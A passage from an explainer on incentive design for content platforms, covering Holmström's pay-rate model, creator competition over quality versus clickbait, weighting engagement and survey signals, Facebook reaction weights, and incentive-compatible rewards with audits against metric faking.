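| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
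| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the platform could pay for quality directly, the best rate would be 1, giving a surplus of 0.5. Applied to the gameable metric, the same rate gives a surplus of −0.5, which is worse than not paying at all. It would still look better on the platform's dashboard, because the metric is four times as high as at 0.25, the best rate for that metric. Users are also better off at the higher rate, but only because creators put in effort that costs twice what users gain from it. Creators will leave unless someone covers that cost.

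The best rate is below 1 even if gaming is harmless. It is 0.5 when $d = 0$ and $k = 1$. Holmström explains that quality is already at its ideal level at a rate of 1, so a slightly lower rate loses almost nothing on quality and reduces wasted effort. His real-world example is the US bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure from sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

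The participation constraint does not change the best rate in this example. At $b = 0.25$ the creator earns 0.125 and spends 0.0625 on effort, which leaves her 0.0625. If she could net 0.1 elsewhere, a fixed payment of 0.0375 would keep her without changing how she works, but keeping her would then cost more than the surplus she creates.

A platform doesn't need to know $k$ or $d$ to tell whether its rate is too high. Creators choose their effort so that its marginal cost equals what it earns, so when the rate rises slightly, their extra cost is $b$ times the extra metric they produce. Raising the rate is worthwhile as long as the extra value to users exceeds that cost, that is, as long as

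$$\frac{\text{extra value to users}}{\text{extra metric}} > b.$$

If a platform raised its rate from 0.10 to 0.12 in the example, the metric would rise by 0.04 and users' value by 0.01. The ratio of the gain in users' value to the gain in the metric is 0.25, so the rate should go up further. In practice, the platform would have to estimate users' value from surveys, express it in money, and wait long enough for creators to change what they make.

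Risk lowers the best rate further, because creators dislike income that depends on luck. In Holmström's linear model, risk makes a creator's income worth $\tfrac{1}{2}rb^2\sigma^2$ less to her, where $r$ is her aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the measure. The best rate becomes $(1-dk)/(1+k+r\sigma^2)$.

In the same model, paying creators only for a noisy measure of quality that they cannot game, such as an average of a few survey answers, yields a surplus of $1/(2(1+r\sigma^2))$. With $r\sigma^2 = 1$ that is 0.25, four times the surplus from the precise but gameable metric, and the two are equal only when $r\sigma^2$ reaches 7. Distortion can therefore reduce surplus much more than noise does, provided that creators can't influence the survey.

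All of this assumes a constant rate per unit. Holmström defends that assumption with the example of a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached it, or can no longer reach it, she pushes sales into the next month. A creator who gets a bonus for reaching a million monthly views would have the same reason to hold back a video, whereas under a constant rate the next view earns the same amount however many came before it.

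### Competition between creators when users can leave

Models of competition between creators often leave gaming out. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) rules out manipulation of the measured outcome, and describes this as a standard assumption in analytical work on incentives. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) assumes that quality is directly observable and lists this among its limitations. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, put gaming at the centre. Their model has four stages:

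1. Two or more creators each make one item, choosing its quality and gaming at the same time as the others.
2. A user arrives at random from a population whose members may differ in how much gaming bothers them.
3. The platform knows how much gaming bothers this user. It sets aside any item that would give her negative utility and recommends the most engaging of the rest.
4. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least zero, which means that it is at least as good as what she could do instead.

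A recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, and she bears the cost of her item whether or not the platform picks it. In the paper's main example, engagement is again $q + g$ and the user's utility is $u_0 + q - dg$, where $u_0$ is the value of an item made with no effort. An item costs $q + \gamma g$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so gaming is always the cheaper way to raise engagement. If users tolerated everything, creators would make no quality at all. They add it only to stop users from leaving, and they add as little as they can:

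$$q = \max(0,\; dg - u_0).$$

Suppose two creators face users with $d = 0.5$ and $u_0 = 0.5$, and that gaming costs $\gamma = 0.25$ per unit. An item can contain up to one unit of gaming before it needs any quality. Each further unit of gaming requires half a unit of quality, bringing the combined cost to 0.75. No creator will spend more than 1, the value of a certain win, which is enough for two units of gaming and half a unit of quality.

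Neither creator can settle on one item, because a rival could beat it with a slightly more engaging one. In equilibrium, each therefore randomises her choice so that an item's chance of winning equals its cost. An item that costs 0.4, for example, wins 40% of the time. With $P$ creators, the probability that a given creator uses at most $g$ units of gaming is $C(g)^{1/(P-1)}$, where $C(g)$ is the cost of an item with that much gaming and just enough quality to keep the user.

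These formulas give the following averages for the recommended item. The last two rows are the paper's comparison cases, in which the platform ranks by quality alone or picks at random from the items users would accept.

| Ranking | Cost of gaming $\gamma$ | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 0.01 |
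| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove more general versions of these patterns. When all users are alike and gaming takes effort or money, an item with more gaming always has at least as much quality as an item with less. A good documentary therefore tends to have a sensational thumbnail, because its quality allows the creator to add one without losing the viewer.

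In the main example, again with identical users, the average quality they consume falls as gaming takes more effort. A creator competing for a prize of fixed value will put in only a limited amount of effort, and each unit of gaming uses up more of it. Ranking by engagement gives users the same average quality as ranking by quality only when gaming takes no effort.

Identical users are also never better off under engagement ranking than under random recommendation, and they are strictly worse off if $u_0$, the value of content made without any effort, is positive. Under engagement ranking, competition drives creators to add gaming until the item is barely worth consuming. Random recommendation gives users $u_0$ if it is positive, and otherwise both methods give them nothing. The result is therefore a criticism of engagement ranking, not an argument for ignoring quality. *Algorithmic Attention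 and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that a feed that matches users to their preferred category regardless of quality gives creators no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses.

The framework also covers watch time, with span treated as quality and moreishness as gaming. The first worked example for Kleinberg and colleagues' session model corresponds to $d = 0.5$. In that model, a platform seeking engagement could leave users with nothing to gain from a session. Competition between creators alone has the same effect in this framework.

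### When users differ in what they tolerate

When all users are identical, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement when the population contains many groups with sufficiently different tolerance for gaming. An example with two groups illustrates why. Suppose gaming takes no effort, $u_0 = 1$, and two creators compete. Half the users reject almost any gaming, and the other half have $d = 2$.

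An item that appeals to the tolerant half drives away the strict half, so each creator has to choose one group. In equilibrium, she chooses each with equal probability. She can expect to win only part of the audience, which gives her less reason to improve quality. Her items average 0.25 units of quality when she aims at the strict users and 0.125 when she aims at the tolerant ones. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant half, and the strict users find nothing worth watching.

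Average engagement is about 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality, one item could attract every user, creators would compete for the whole audience, and engagement would average 0.67. But if all users had $d = 2$, engagement would average 1.5 under ranking by engagement, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality.

An advertising-funded platform could therefore have a selfish reason to reward quality, but only if its users differ enough. It would also need to observe quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest using occasional user feedback, which would allow a noisy version of quality ranking, but they do not work out how much noise there can be before the result fails.

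Diversity among users weakens other conclusions as well. With $N$ sufficiently different groups, the average quality consumed under engagement ranking can be as low as $1/N$ even when gaming takes no effort, compared with two thirds under quality ranking. In the watch-time version with two groups, engagement ranking produces higher user welfare than random recommendation in some cases where the groups are similar, and lower welfare in some where they are far apart.

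### A check against Twitter data

To test the prediction that quality and gaming rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used survey answers that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. They used readers' ratings of the tweet author's anger, from 0 to 4, as a measure of gaming, and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlations between the two measures were as follows.

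| Tweets | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All of these correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are weak. Immorlica and colleagues think this may be because people rate anger differently. In the engagement-based feed, the correlation across all tweets is higher than the correlation within either political or other tweets, so part of it probably reflects a difference between the two groups.

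Likes are themselves a form of engagement, which is the larger difficulty. If anger attracts likes, angrier tweets will get more of them even when all the tweets are equally good. Epstein and colleagues found that likes reflect users' values better than replies do, but a stronger test would use readers' own judgements of how good each tweet was.

A positive correlation between quality and gaming would not confirm this model over simpler ones. In the single-creator example, quality is $b$ and gaming is $kb$, so anyone who earns more per unit of engagement produces more of both. The finding does count against the idea that a platform can find good content by screening out clickbait.

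### Whether making gaming costlier helps

In the single-creator example, making gaming harder always helps. It reduces gaming at a given pay rate without changing quality, and it lets the platform pay a higher rate. Halving $k$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the best rate from 0.25 to 0.5 and the surplus from 0.0625 to 0.1875. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, however, making gaming harder can lower the quality that users consume.

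This result depends on the assumption that users leave. Adding that assumption to the single-creator example, with $d = 0.5$ and $u_0 = 0$, shows its effect alone. The creator now earns nothing unless quality is at least half of gaming. When gaming is very easy, at $k = 8$, she produces $4b$ of gaming and the $2b$ of quality needed to keep the user. At $k = 4$ she produces $3b$ and $1.5b$, and at $k = 2$ she produces $2b$ and $b$. Quality halves between $k = 8$ and $k = 2$ because she has less gaming to make up for. Below $k = 2$ the threat of users leaving no longer affects her choice, quality stays at $b$, and users begin to gain.

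Competition for a fixed prize does not by itself reverse the result. If two creators with the same costs as in the single-creator example competed for one recommendation and users never left, each would produce quality and gaming in the ratio 1 to $k$. The most engaging item would contain $\sqrt{2/(1+k)}$ units of quality, which rises from 1 to about 1.15 as $k$ falls from 1 to 0.5.

The two models also use different measures of success. Surplus includes the harm from gaming, but average quality consumed does not. In the table for two competing creators, raising the cost of gaming from 0 to 0.5 lowers quality from 0.67 to 0.10, yet users end up slightly better off because gaming also falls. In that example, where users are identical, raising that cost never reduces their welfare. Immorlica and colleagues solve the case of mixed users only when gaming is free, so it remains open whether this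 holds more widely.

This weakens their recommendation that platforms publish their metrics, as Twitter did in 2023. They argue that creators who know the formula waste less effort working out how to game it and can put more into quality. But in the main example, where users are identical, all of the extra quality only offsets extra gaming, so users are no better off. Publishing may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting outsiders check what a platform rewards.

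Designers can rely on users leaving to discourage some kinds of gaming more than others. The model assumes that people can judge an item before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A misleading thumbnail works because viewers cannot judge the item until they have clicked, and a feed that is hard to stop scrolling keeps people who would rather have stopped. In the linear version of the model, creators who face no risk of losing users make content with no quality. A platform can find out whether creators face that risk by tracking how quickly people abandon a creator after a disappointing item, and whether the creator's later items lose exposure as a result.

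## Choosing and weighting the signals that rewards depend on

Where the risk of losing users does not restrain gaming, a platform has to rely on what it chooses to measure. Most rankings add up several predicted behaviours, so the choice is mainly about how much a click should count against a like, a comment or a survey answer. Employees usually set these weights from experiments, surveys and their own judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer one of the few formal methods. They describe each behaviour by three properties:

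- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour towards an item she values, on reflection, than towards one she doesn't. People click on good and bad videos alike, but they mostly recommend the good ones.
- *Noise* is the random error in the platform's prediction of the behaviour. Rare behaviours tend to be noisier because the platform has fewer examples to learn from.
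- *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a creator to increase the behaviour without improving the item.

### The best weights for users

In the model, two creators each offer one item, and the user values one more than the other. The platform predicts each behaviour $j$ for both items. On average, the prediction is $f_j$ higher for the better item, where $f_j$ is the behaviour's value-faithfulness. Each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with variance $\sigma_j^2$.

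With weights $w_j$, the better item leads by $\sum_j w_j f_j$ on average, and the difference between the two items' errors has variance $2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$. The better item therefore comes first with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Maximising $P$ means maximising the fraction. Setting its derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

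$$\frac{f_j}{\sum_k w_k f_k} = \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_j^* \propto \frac{f_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

The sums are the same for every behaviour, which is why they drop out. The best weight is value-faithfulness divided by variance.

Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1, and a survey signal has 0.8 for both. The formula gives clicks a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the survey a weight of 0.8/0.8 = 1.

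| Weighting | Clicks : survey | Better item comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 1 : 0 | 67% |
| Survey alone | 0 : 1 | 74% |
| Faithfulness only | 1 : 4 | 75% |
| Faithfulness ÷ variance | 2 : 1 | 78% |

A signal with a smaller weight can contribute more to the accuracy of the ranking. At the best weights, each signal contributes $f_j^2/\sigma_j^2$, which is 0.4 for clicks and 0.8 for the survey. The survey therefore contributes two thirds of the total, although it has half the weight of clicks. If the platform collected four times as many answers and this cut the survey's variance to 0.2, the best weights would become 2 to 1 in favour of the survey, and the better item would come first 91% of the time.

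This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be about 0.9 to 1, and adding clicks to the survey would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. Some correlation is likely when a platform predicts everything with one model. In simulations with many items, Milli and colleagues found that the formula came close to the best weights when the valued items resembled one another, but not when they varied.

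### Emoji reactions and a test on Facebook links

Facebook once gave very different reactions the same weight. In 2016 it added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to its like button, and from 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes, according to internal documents quoted in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the company considered an emoji a sign of a stronger impression because choosing one took an extra step. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

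The "haha" reaction was a bad sign too, at least on political posts. An internal Facebook study from July 2020, quoted in a news report carried by Canal Meio, found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post had, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. In the model's terms, "haha" had negative value-faithfulness on those posts, but Facebook was giving it a positive weight. That September the company approved new weights of 0 for "angry", 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sorry", and 2 for "love" and "care". After the weight on "angry" fell to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

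Milli and colleagues tested their formula on links from 2017 that drew at least 100,000 views in a month, taken from a dataset of about 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. They compared three sets of weights for the six reactions: Facebook's own (1 for a like, 5 for every other reaction), faithfulness only, and faithfulness divided by variance.

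The dataset has no survey answers, so the researchers used the "love" reaction as a stand-in for value. They measured every other reaction's faithfulness by the correlation between its count and the count of loves, and calculated a link's total value by adding up its reactions, weighted by those correlations. Weighting by faithfulness alone put the most weight on loves and likes, while dividing faithfulness by variance put the most weight on loves and wows. The ranking that allowed for variance delivered the most value by this measure. It also contained the least misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and linked to the highest-quality sites, according to expert ratings.

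The results on misinformation and site quality are the most convincing, because neither measure depends on loves. The gain in value over Facebook's weights is weaker evidence, since Facebook did not choose its weights to maximise loves. "Love" is also a form of engagement, and a touching but false story can attract many loves. Correlating counts also favours popular links, which collect more of every reaction because more people see them, so even anger may appear to correlate with value.

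Some of the noise in the data is artificial, because Facebook added random errors to the counts to protect privacy. These errors had a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for each emoji. Milli and colleagues used a regression method that allows for them, but the extra noise may still have helped shift weight away from likes. A platform using its own records would not have this problem. The test also did not account for how people who publish links might respond.

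### Why gaming drops out of the formula, and when it returns

The full model lets creators respond by pushing up each behaviour artificially. Raising behaviour $j$ by $e_j$ costs a creator $a_j e_j^2/2$, where $a_j$ is its strategy-robustness, and coming first is worth 1 to her. She adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth:

$$a_j e_j = h\,w_j$$

Here $h$ is how much a small rise in a creator's score improves her chance of coming first. Since one creator's gain is the other's loss, $h$ is the same for both. If their costs are also the same, they make the same effort, so both scores rise equally and their order doesn't change. The user gets the better item as often as she would without gaming, so the best weights for her do not depend on $a_j$.

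In the worked example, with $a_j = 1$ for both signals, each of the two creators spends 0.09 on gaming to stay level with the other under the 2 to 1 weights, compared with 0.03 under the survey alone. Weights chosen for creators' benefit would therefore favour signals that are hard to game.

For users, the result assumes that gaming is harmless. Milli and colleagues point out that it would not hold if effort improved the item, and it fails for the same reason if effort makes the item worse. Under the 2 to 1 weights, each creator in the example adds 0.38 units of click gaming. Suppose that getting the better item is worth 1 to the user, that each unit of click gaming reduces her welfare by $d$, and that effort aimed at the survey does her no harm. Her welfare is 0.78 − 0.38$d$ under the "optimal" weights and 0.74 under the survey alone, so she is better off if the platform ignores clicks once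 $d$ exceeds about 0.12.

The result also depends on both creators being equally good at gaming. Suppose the creator of the worse item runs a content farm that can inflate clicks at half the usual cost. She will then inflate them twice as much as her rival. Under the 2 to 1 weights, the better item comes first only 55% of the time, while under the survey alone it still does so 74% of the time. A platform can start with the formula, but it should then reduce the weight of any signal that is easy to game, especially if the people who game it best make the worst content.

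### Why competition favours less biased estimates

Creators also choose their subjects and styles to suit the platform's estimates of users' tastes. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, studied how this affects the trade-off between bias and noise in those estimates. In their model, the platform estimates each user's tastes from noisy ratings and regularises the estimates by shrinking them towards zero. Stronger regularisation (a higher $\lambda$) makes the estimates less noisy but more biased.

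The distortion favours popular content. Suppose a platform has nine mainstream items and one niche item, and a user's true taste is 0.8 for mainstream and 0.6 for niche. Ignoring random errors, regularisation multiplies the mainstream value by $9/(9+\lambda)$ and the niche value by $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the platform estimates her tastes at 0.72 for mainstream and 0.30 for niche.

If the content is fixed, this does no damage, because the platform still correctly recommends a mainstream item, and regularisation keeps one stray rating of the niche item from skewing its choice. But creators who can adapt will make content that matches the estimate. The user wanted a blend of mainstream and niche in the ratio 4 to 3, but she gets one in the ratio 12 to 5, which gives her 97% of the utility of an ideal match. At $\lambda = 10$ she would get only 88%.

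Wang and colleagues proved that the best $\lambda$ for users with mainstream tastes is lower when creators adapt than when content is fixed, provided that the platform has enough creators and the size of the errors meets some conditions. For users with niche tastes, the best $\lambda$ is low in both cases. In simulations built from MovieLens film ratings, the best $\lambda$ was 0.8 with fixed content and between 0.2 and 0.4 with adapting creators. With Amazon video reviews, it fell from 0.4 or 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.3. In 32 further comparisons using other datasets, sizes and methods, it was lower with adapting creators in 30 and the same in two.

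These creators were simulated, could not game the system and could change only the kind of content they made, not its quality. The study concerns estimates of taste, so it applies to signal weights only by analogy. Clicks are like the steady but distorted estimate, while survey answers are like the noisy but more faithful one. If the analogy holds, a platform whose creators adapt should give surveys more weight than $f_j/\sigma_j^2$, because creators will tailor their work to any errors in the score. The examples with harmful and unequal gaming support the same conclusion, as does Holmström's model, in which a noisy measure that creators couldn't influence worked better than a precise one that they could.

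### What platforms have published

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an industry workshop whose participants agreed that surveys about single items can improve retention. Five of the seven platforms present already ranked content by predicted survey answers. The predictions are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

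One reason is that survey data are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a satisfaction question with about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* explains that the company's engineers train a separate part of the model on the answers so that the far more plentiful behavioural data don't outweigh them.

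Three other accounts report results from live systems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey on whether videos match people's interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, compared with 63.2% for the survey-based model. In *USM* (2024), Yu, Wen and colleagues added predicted survey answers to TikTok's weighted score as extra terms. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a question at Meta about whether people would come back.

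| Source | What the survey asks | Reported effect of using it in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | How well the video matches your interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, engagement +5.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether you liked the video; whether it was suitable | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57%, "inappropriate" answers −2.06% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | How likely you are to return for more posts like this | Sessions per user +0.03%, reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |

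Meta and TikTok were assessing their own products. Better answers to the same survey that trained the model are the least surprising result. Falls in reports and dislikes are better evidence because users gave that feedback separately. The Reels model also takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so its errors are likely to be correlated with the errors in those predictions. If so, adding the two together helps less than the formula suggests.

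The choice of question largely determines what the signal rewards. Bakhshi and colleagues compared the question about returning with "Was this video worth your time?" and the one about interests, using about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Only the question about returning helped predict who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. This makes it useful to a platform whose goal is retention, but it is weaker evidence of user welfare, since people also return out of habit. Cunningham and colleagues add that some companies experiment with wording until they find a question whose answers agree with their existing quality measures. Such a question can make an existing policy seem legitimate without testing it.

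Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. Using these scores can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

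Negative feedback is rare but informative. A Facebook analysis in 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, ranking with predicted dislikes improved answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. However, some users report or hide posts to bury them, so some platforms cap the effect of negative feedback or give each user a trust score.

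Another signal is the variety of people who respond to an item. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with responses from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. This signal may also be harder to game, since a creator's loyal fans cannot produce it on their own.

### A checklist for admitting a signal

1. Check that it goes with value. Using answers from the survey of single items, subtract the rate of the behaviour on items people did not value from the rate on items they did. If people liked 90 of 600 valued items (15%) and 20 of 400 others (5%), the faithfulness of a like is 0.10. Repeat this for each major subject. Where the result is negative, the weight should be zero or negative.

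2. Measure its noise. Retrain the prediction model on repeated random samples of the data and record how much its predictions vary. A signal that is both noisier and less faithful than another should get a smaller weight, and a platform can apply this rule without exact estimates.

3. Find out what it adds. Compare rankings with and without the signal against survey answers that played no part in training. If its errors closely follow those of a signal already in use, it may add almost nothing.

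4. Work out the cheapest way to raise it. Ask creators how they would do it, and whether the result would be better or worse for viewers. Milli and colleagues consider strategy-robustness the hardest property to measure, and suggest relying on creators' testimony and knowledge of the field. A survey shown to a random sample is harder for an organised group to flood than a button that is always available.

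5. Look for missing people and missing items. TikTok's engineers weight each answer by the inverse of the user's estimated chance of responding, so someone with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Kuaishou asks its question only after seven seconds or half the video, which leaves out everything people abandon at once. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos.

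6. Limit how much it can do. Nieman Lab describes Facebook posts with scores as high as a billion, which stayed at the top of the feed even after the company halved their scores as a penalty. A cap on each signal's contribution prevents this. For uncertain predictions, a platform can copy the rule in *Retentive Relevance*, which promotes a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76%, demotes it below 38%, and otherwise leaves its score alone.

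## Checking whether a reward scheme is incentive compatible for creators

Once a platform has chosen its signals, it has to check that creators will earn more by serving users than by doing anything else. It lists the options open to each kind of creator and compares the creator's profit from each.

### Two constraints for each kind of creator

Economists call an agent's private information her *type*. Here the type $\theta$ is a creator's ability, which determines her cost $c_\theta$ of producing a unit of quality. The platform knows roughly how common each type is, but it can't tell who is who or watch anyone work. For each type it designs an offer, which is a reward $t_\theta$ for $q_\theta$ units of quality. If a creator could earn nothing elsewhere, the participation constraint is

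$$t_\theta - c_\theta q_\theta \ge 0$$

and the incentive constraint, for every other type $\theta'$, is

$$t_\theta - c_\theta q_\theta \ge t_{\theta'} - c_\theta q_{\theta'}.$$

The incentive constraint compares her profit from her own offer with her profit from posing as someone else.

Suppose a unit of quality costs a low-ability creator 1 and a high-ability creator 0.5. The platform wants 1 unit from the low-ability creator, for which it pays 1, and 4 units from the high-ability creator. Paying the high-ability creator 2 would cover her costs, but she could make a profit of 0.5 by producing 1 unit and collecting 1, so the platform must pay her at least 2.5. The extra 0.5 is her *information rent*, the reward a more able agent must receive because her ability is hidden. The low-ability creator doesn't imitate her, because 4 units would cost 4 and bring in only 2.5.

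The rent equals the difference in unit costs times the quality the platform wants from the low-ability creator, so the platform can reduce it by asking her for less. Suppose $q$ units are worth $2\sqrt{q}$ to users and the two types are equally common. Total surplus is highest when the low-ability creator produces 1 unit and the high-ability creator produces 4. A platform that maximises user value minus its own payments would ask the low-ability creator for only 4/9 of a unit. The surplus from her work falls from 1 to 0.89, but the rent falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same pattern for a seller who can't tell keen customers from lukewarm ones. A platform that cares only about total surplus would stay at 1 and 4 units, since the rent only transfers money.

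Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, work this out for a continuous range of costs. Their platform buys content from human creators and supplements it with AI-generated content. Creators report their costs, and a platform that wants to spend as little as possible replaces each reported cost $c$ with a *virtual cost*

$$c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}$$

where $F(c)$ is the probability that a creator's cost is at most $c$, and $f$ is the matching density. If all costs from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the virtual cost is $2c - 0.5$. The platform then treats the least able creator as if she cost 1.5 per unit, and buys less from her. To use this formula, it needs a good estimate of how costs vary between creators, which few platforms are likely to have.

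### Why a pay schedule can replace asking

A platform could also run contests, hold auctions or pay bonuses in tiers, but the revelation principle means the designer only has to search among schemes that ask creators for their types and give them no reason to lie. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) notes that the principle also covers hidden actions. The platform then asks each creator for her type and tells her what to make, and she must have no reason to lie or disobey. With two types, the designer has to choose two amounts and two rewards that satisfy four inequalities. If no offers satisfying these inequalities give users what the designer wants, no contest or auction will either.

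The platform can infer creators' ability from what they choose to make, so it doesn't have to ask them. It can publish a schedule that pays 1 for the first unit of quality and slightly more than 0.5 for each of the next three. The low-ability creator stops after one unit, because a second would cost her 1 and pay only slightly more than 0.5. The high-ability creator produces all four. This works only if the platform can measure the quality creators deliver.

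The principle also assumes that the platform keeps to its rule. Suppose it instead revises its offers every month. A high-ability creator who makes 4 units in the first month has shown what she can do, and the platform can pay her just 2 from then on. She would rather pose as low-ability and earn 0.5 every month. To prevent this, the platform has to pay her 3 in the first month if they deal with each other for two months, and 4.5 if they do so for five. But at 4.5, low-ability creators would profit by producing 4 units once, at a cost of 4, and quitting, so the platform could no longer tell the two types apart in the first month. Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*.

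Many creators post on several platforms, so their best response to one platform's reward schedule depends on what the others pay. According to the MIT notes, the revelation principle does not carry over to an agent who deals with several principals at once. A designer who searches only among truthful schemes may therefore miss outcomes that creators could reach.

### When creators can fake the metric

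So far the platform has paid for quality itself. Now suppose it pays for a metric instead. A creator can raise the metric by one unit either by producing a unit of quality or by faking the increase at a cost of $\gamma$, for example by buying clicks. The platform still pays 1 for a metric of 1 and 2.5 for a metric of 4.

| Cost of faking $\gamma$ | Low-ability creator | High-ability creator | Total quality | Total pay |
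|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fakes 4, profit 1.5 | Fakes 4, profit 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.75 | Fakes 1, profit 0.25 | Produces 4, profit 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | Produces 1, profit 0 | Produces 4, profit 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.75$, the platform cannot detect dishonesty from the metric, because it records scores of 1 and 4 and pays out 3.5, exactly as it would if both creators were honest.

In general, raising the metric honestly must cost each type less than faking it. If $\gamma_\theta$ is what a unit of faking costs type $\theta$, the condition is

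$$c_\theta < \gamma_\theta \quad \text{for every type } \theta.$$

This condition does not depend on how much the platform pays, because a higher reward makes honest work and faking more attractive by the same amount. A platform therefore cannot make creators honest just by paying more for the metric.

When marginal cost rises with effort, the same comparison applies to the next unit of each activity. In the earlier single-creator example, where gaming costs $g^2/(2k)$, the first bit of gaming costs almost nothing, so every creator games a little at any positive pay rate and the platform can only limit how much.

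Creators with the highest honest costs are the first to fake. If a platform cannot stop them, it may do better to withdraw the offer they are exploiting. At $\gamma = 0.75$, it could pay 2 for a metric of 4 and nothing for any other metric. Low-ability creators would decline, because faking 4 units costs 3. The high-ability creator would accept, because she no longer has an easier offer to take instead. Users would get the same 4 units of quality as before, and the platform would pay 2 instead of 3.5. But beginners would earn nothing, including some who would have improved.

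### Audits, penalties, delayed pay and better signals

Suppose an audit exposes a faker with probability $a$, and the platform then withholds her reward $t$ and imposes a penalty $F$. Faking $m$ units no longer pays if

$$a\,(t + F) \ge (c_\theta - \gamma_\theta)\,m.$$

The low-ability creator gains 0.25 by faking at $\gamma = 0.75$. If the only punishment is losing her reward of 1, the platform has to catch her a quarter of the time. A further penalty of 4 lowers that to one time in twenty. If audits sometimes accuse honest creators, $a$ becomes the probability of catching a faker minus the probability of accusing an honest creator. The platform must also pay honest creators more to make up for the risk, or some will leave.

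Platforms seldom fine creators, but they can remove them, and a removed creator loses her future profits. In the example, the high-ability creator would lose 0.5 a month. The low-ability creator, who is more tempted to fake, would lose nothing because honest work earns her no profit. The platform can give her a profit to lose by paying her 1.2 instead of 1. But this makes imitating her more attractive to the high-ability creator, whose rent therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

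Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, built a scheme that relies on removal alone. Each creator has one item, whose average value to users after the click, $\mu$, is fixed. She chooses its click rate $s$, for instance through the thumbnail, and wants as many clicks as possible. The platform also likes clicks, but it dislikes a mismatch between promise and content. In the paper's main example, each showing is worth

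$$u(s,\mu) = s\mu - 5(s-\mu)^2$$

to the platform, which is highest when the click rate is 10% above the item's value. For an item worth 0.8, the ideal click rate is 0.88 and a showing is worth 0.672.

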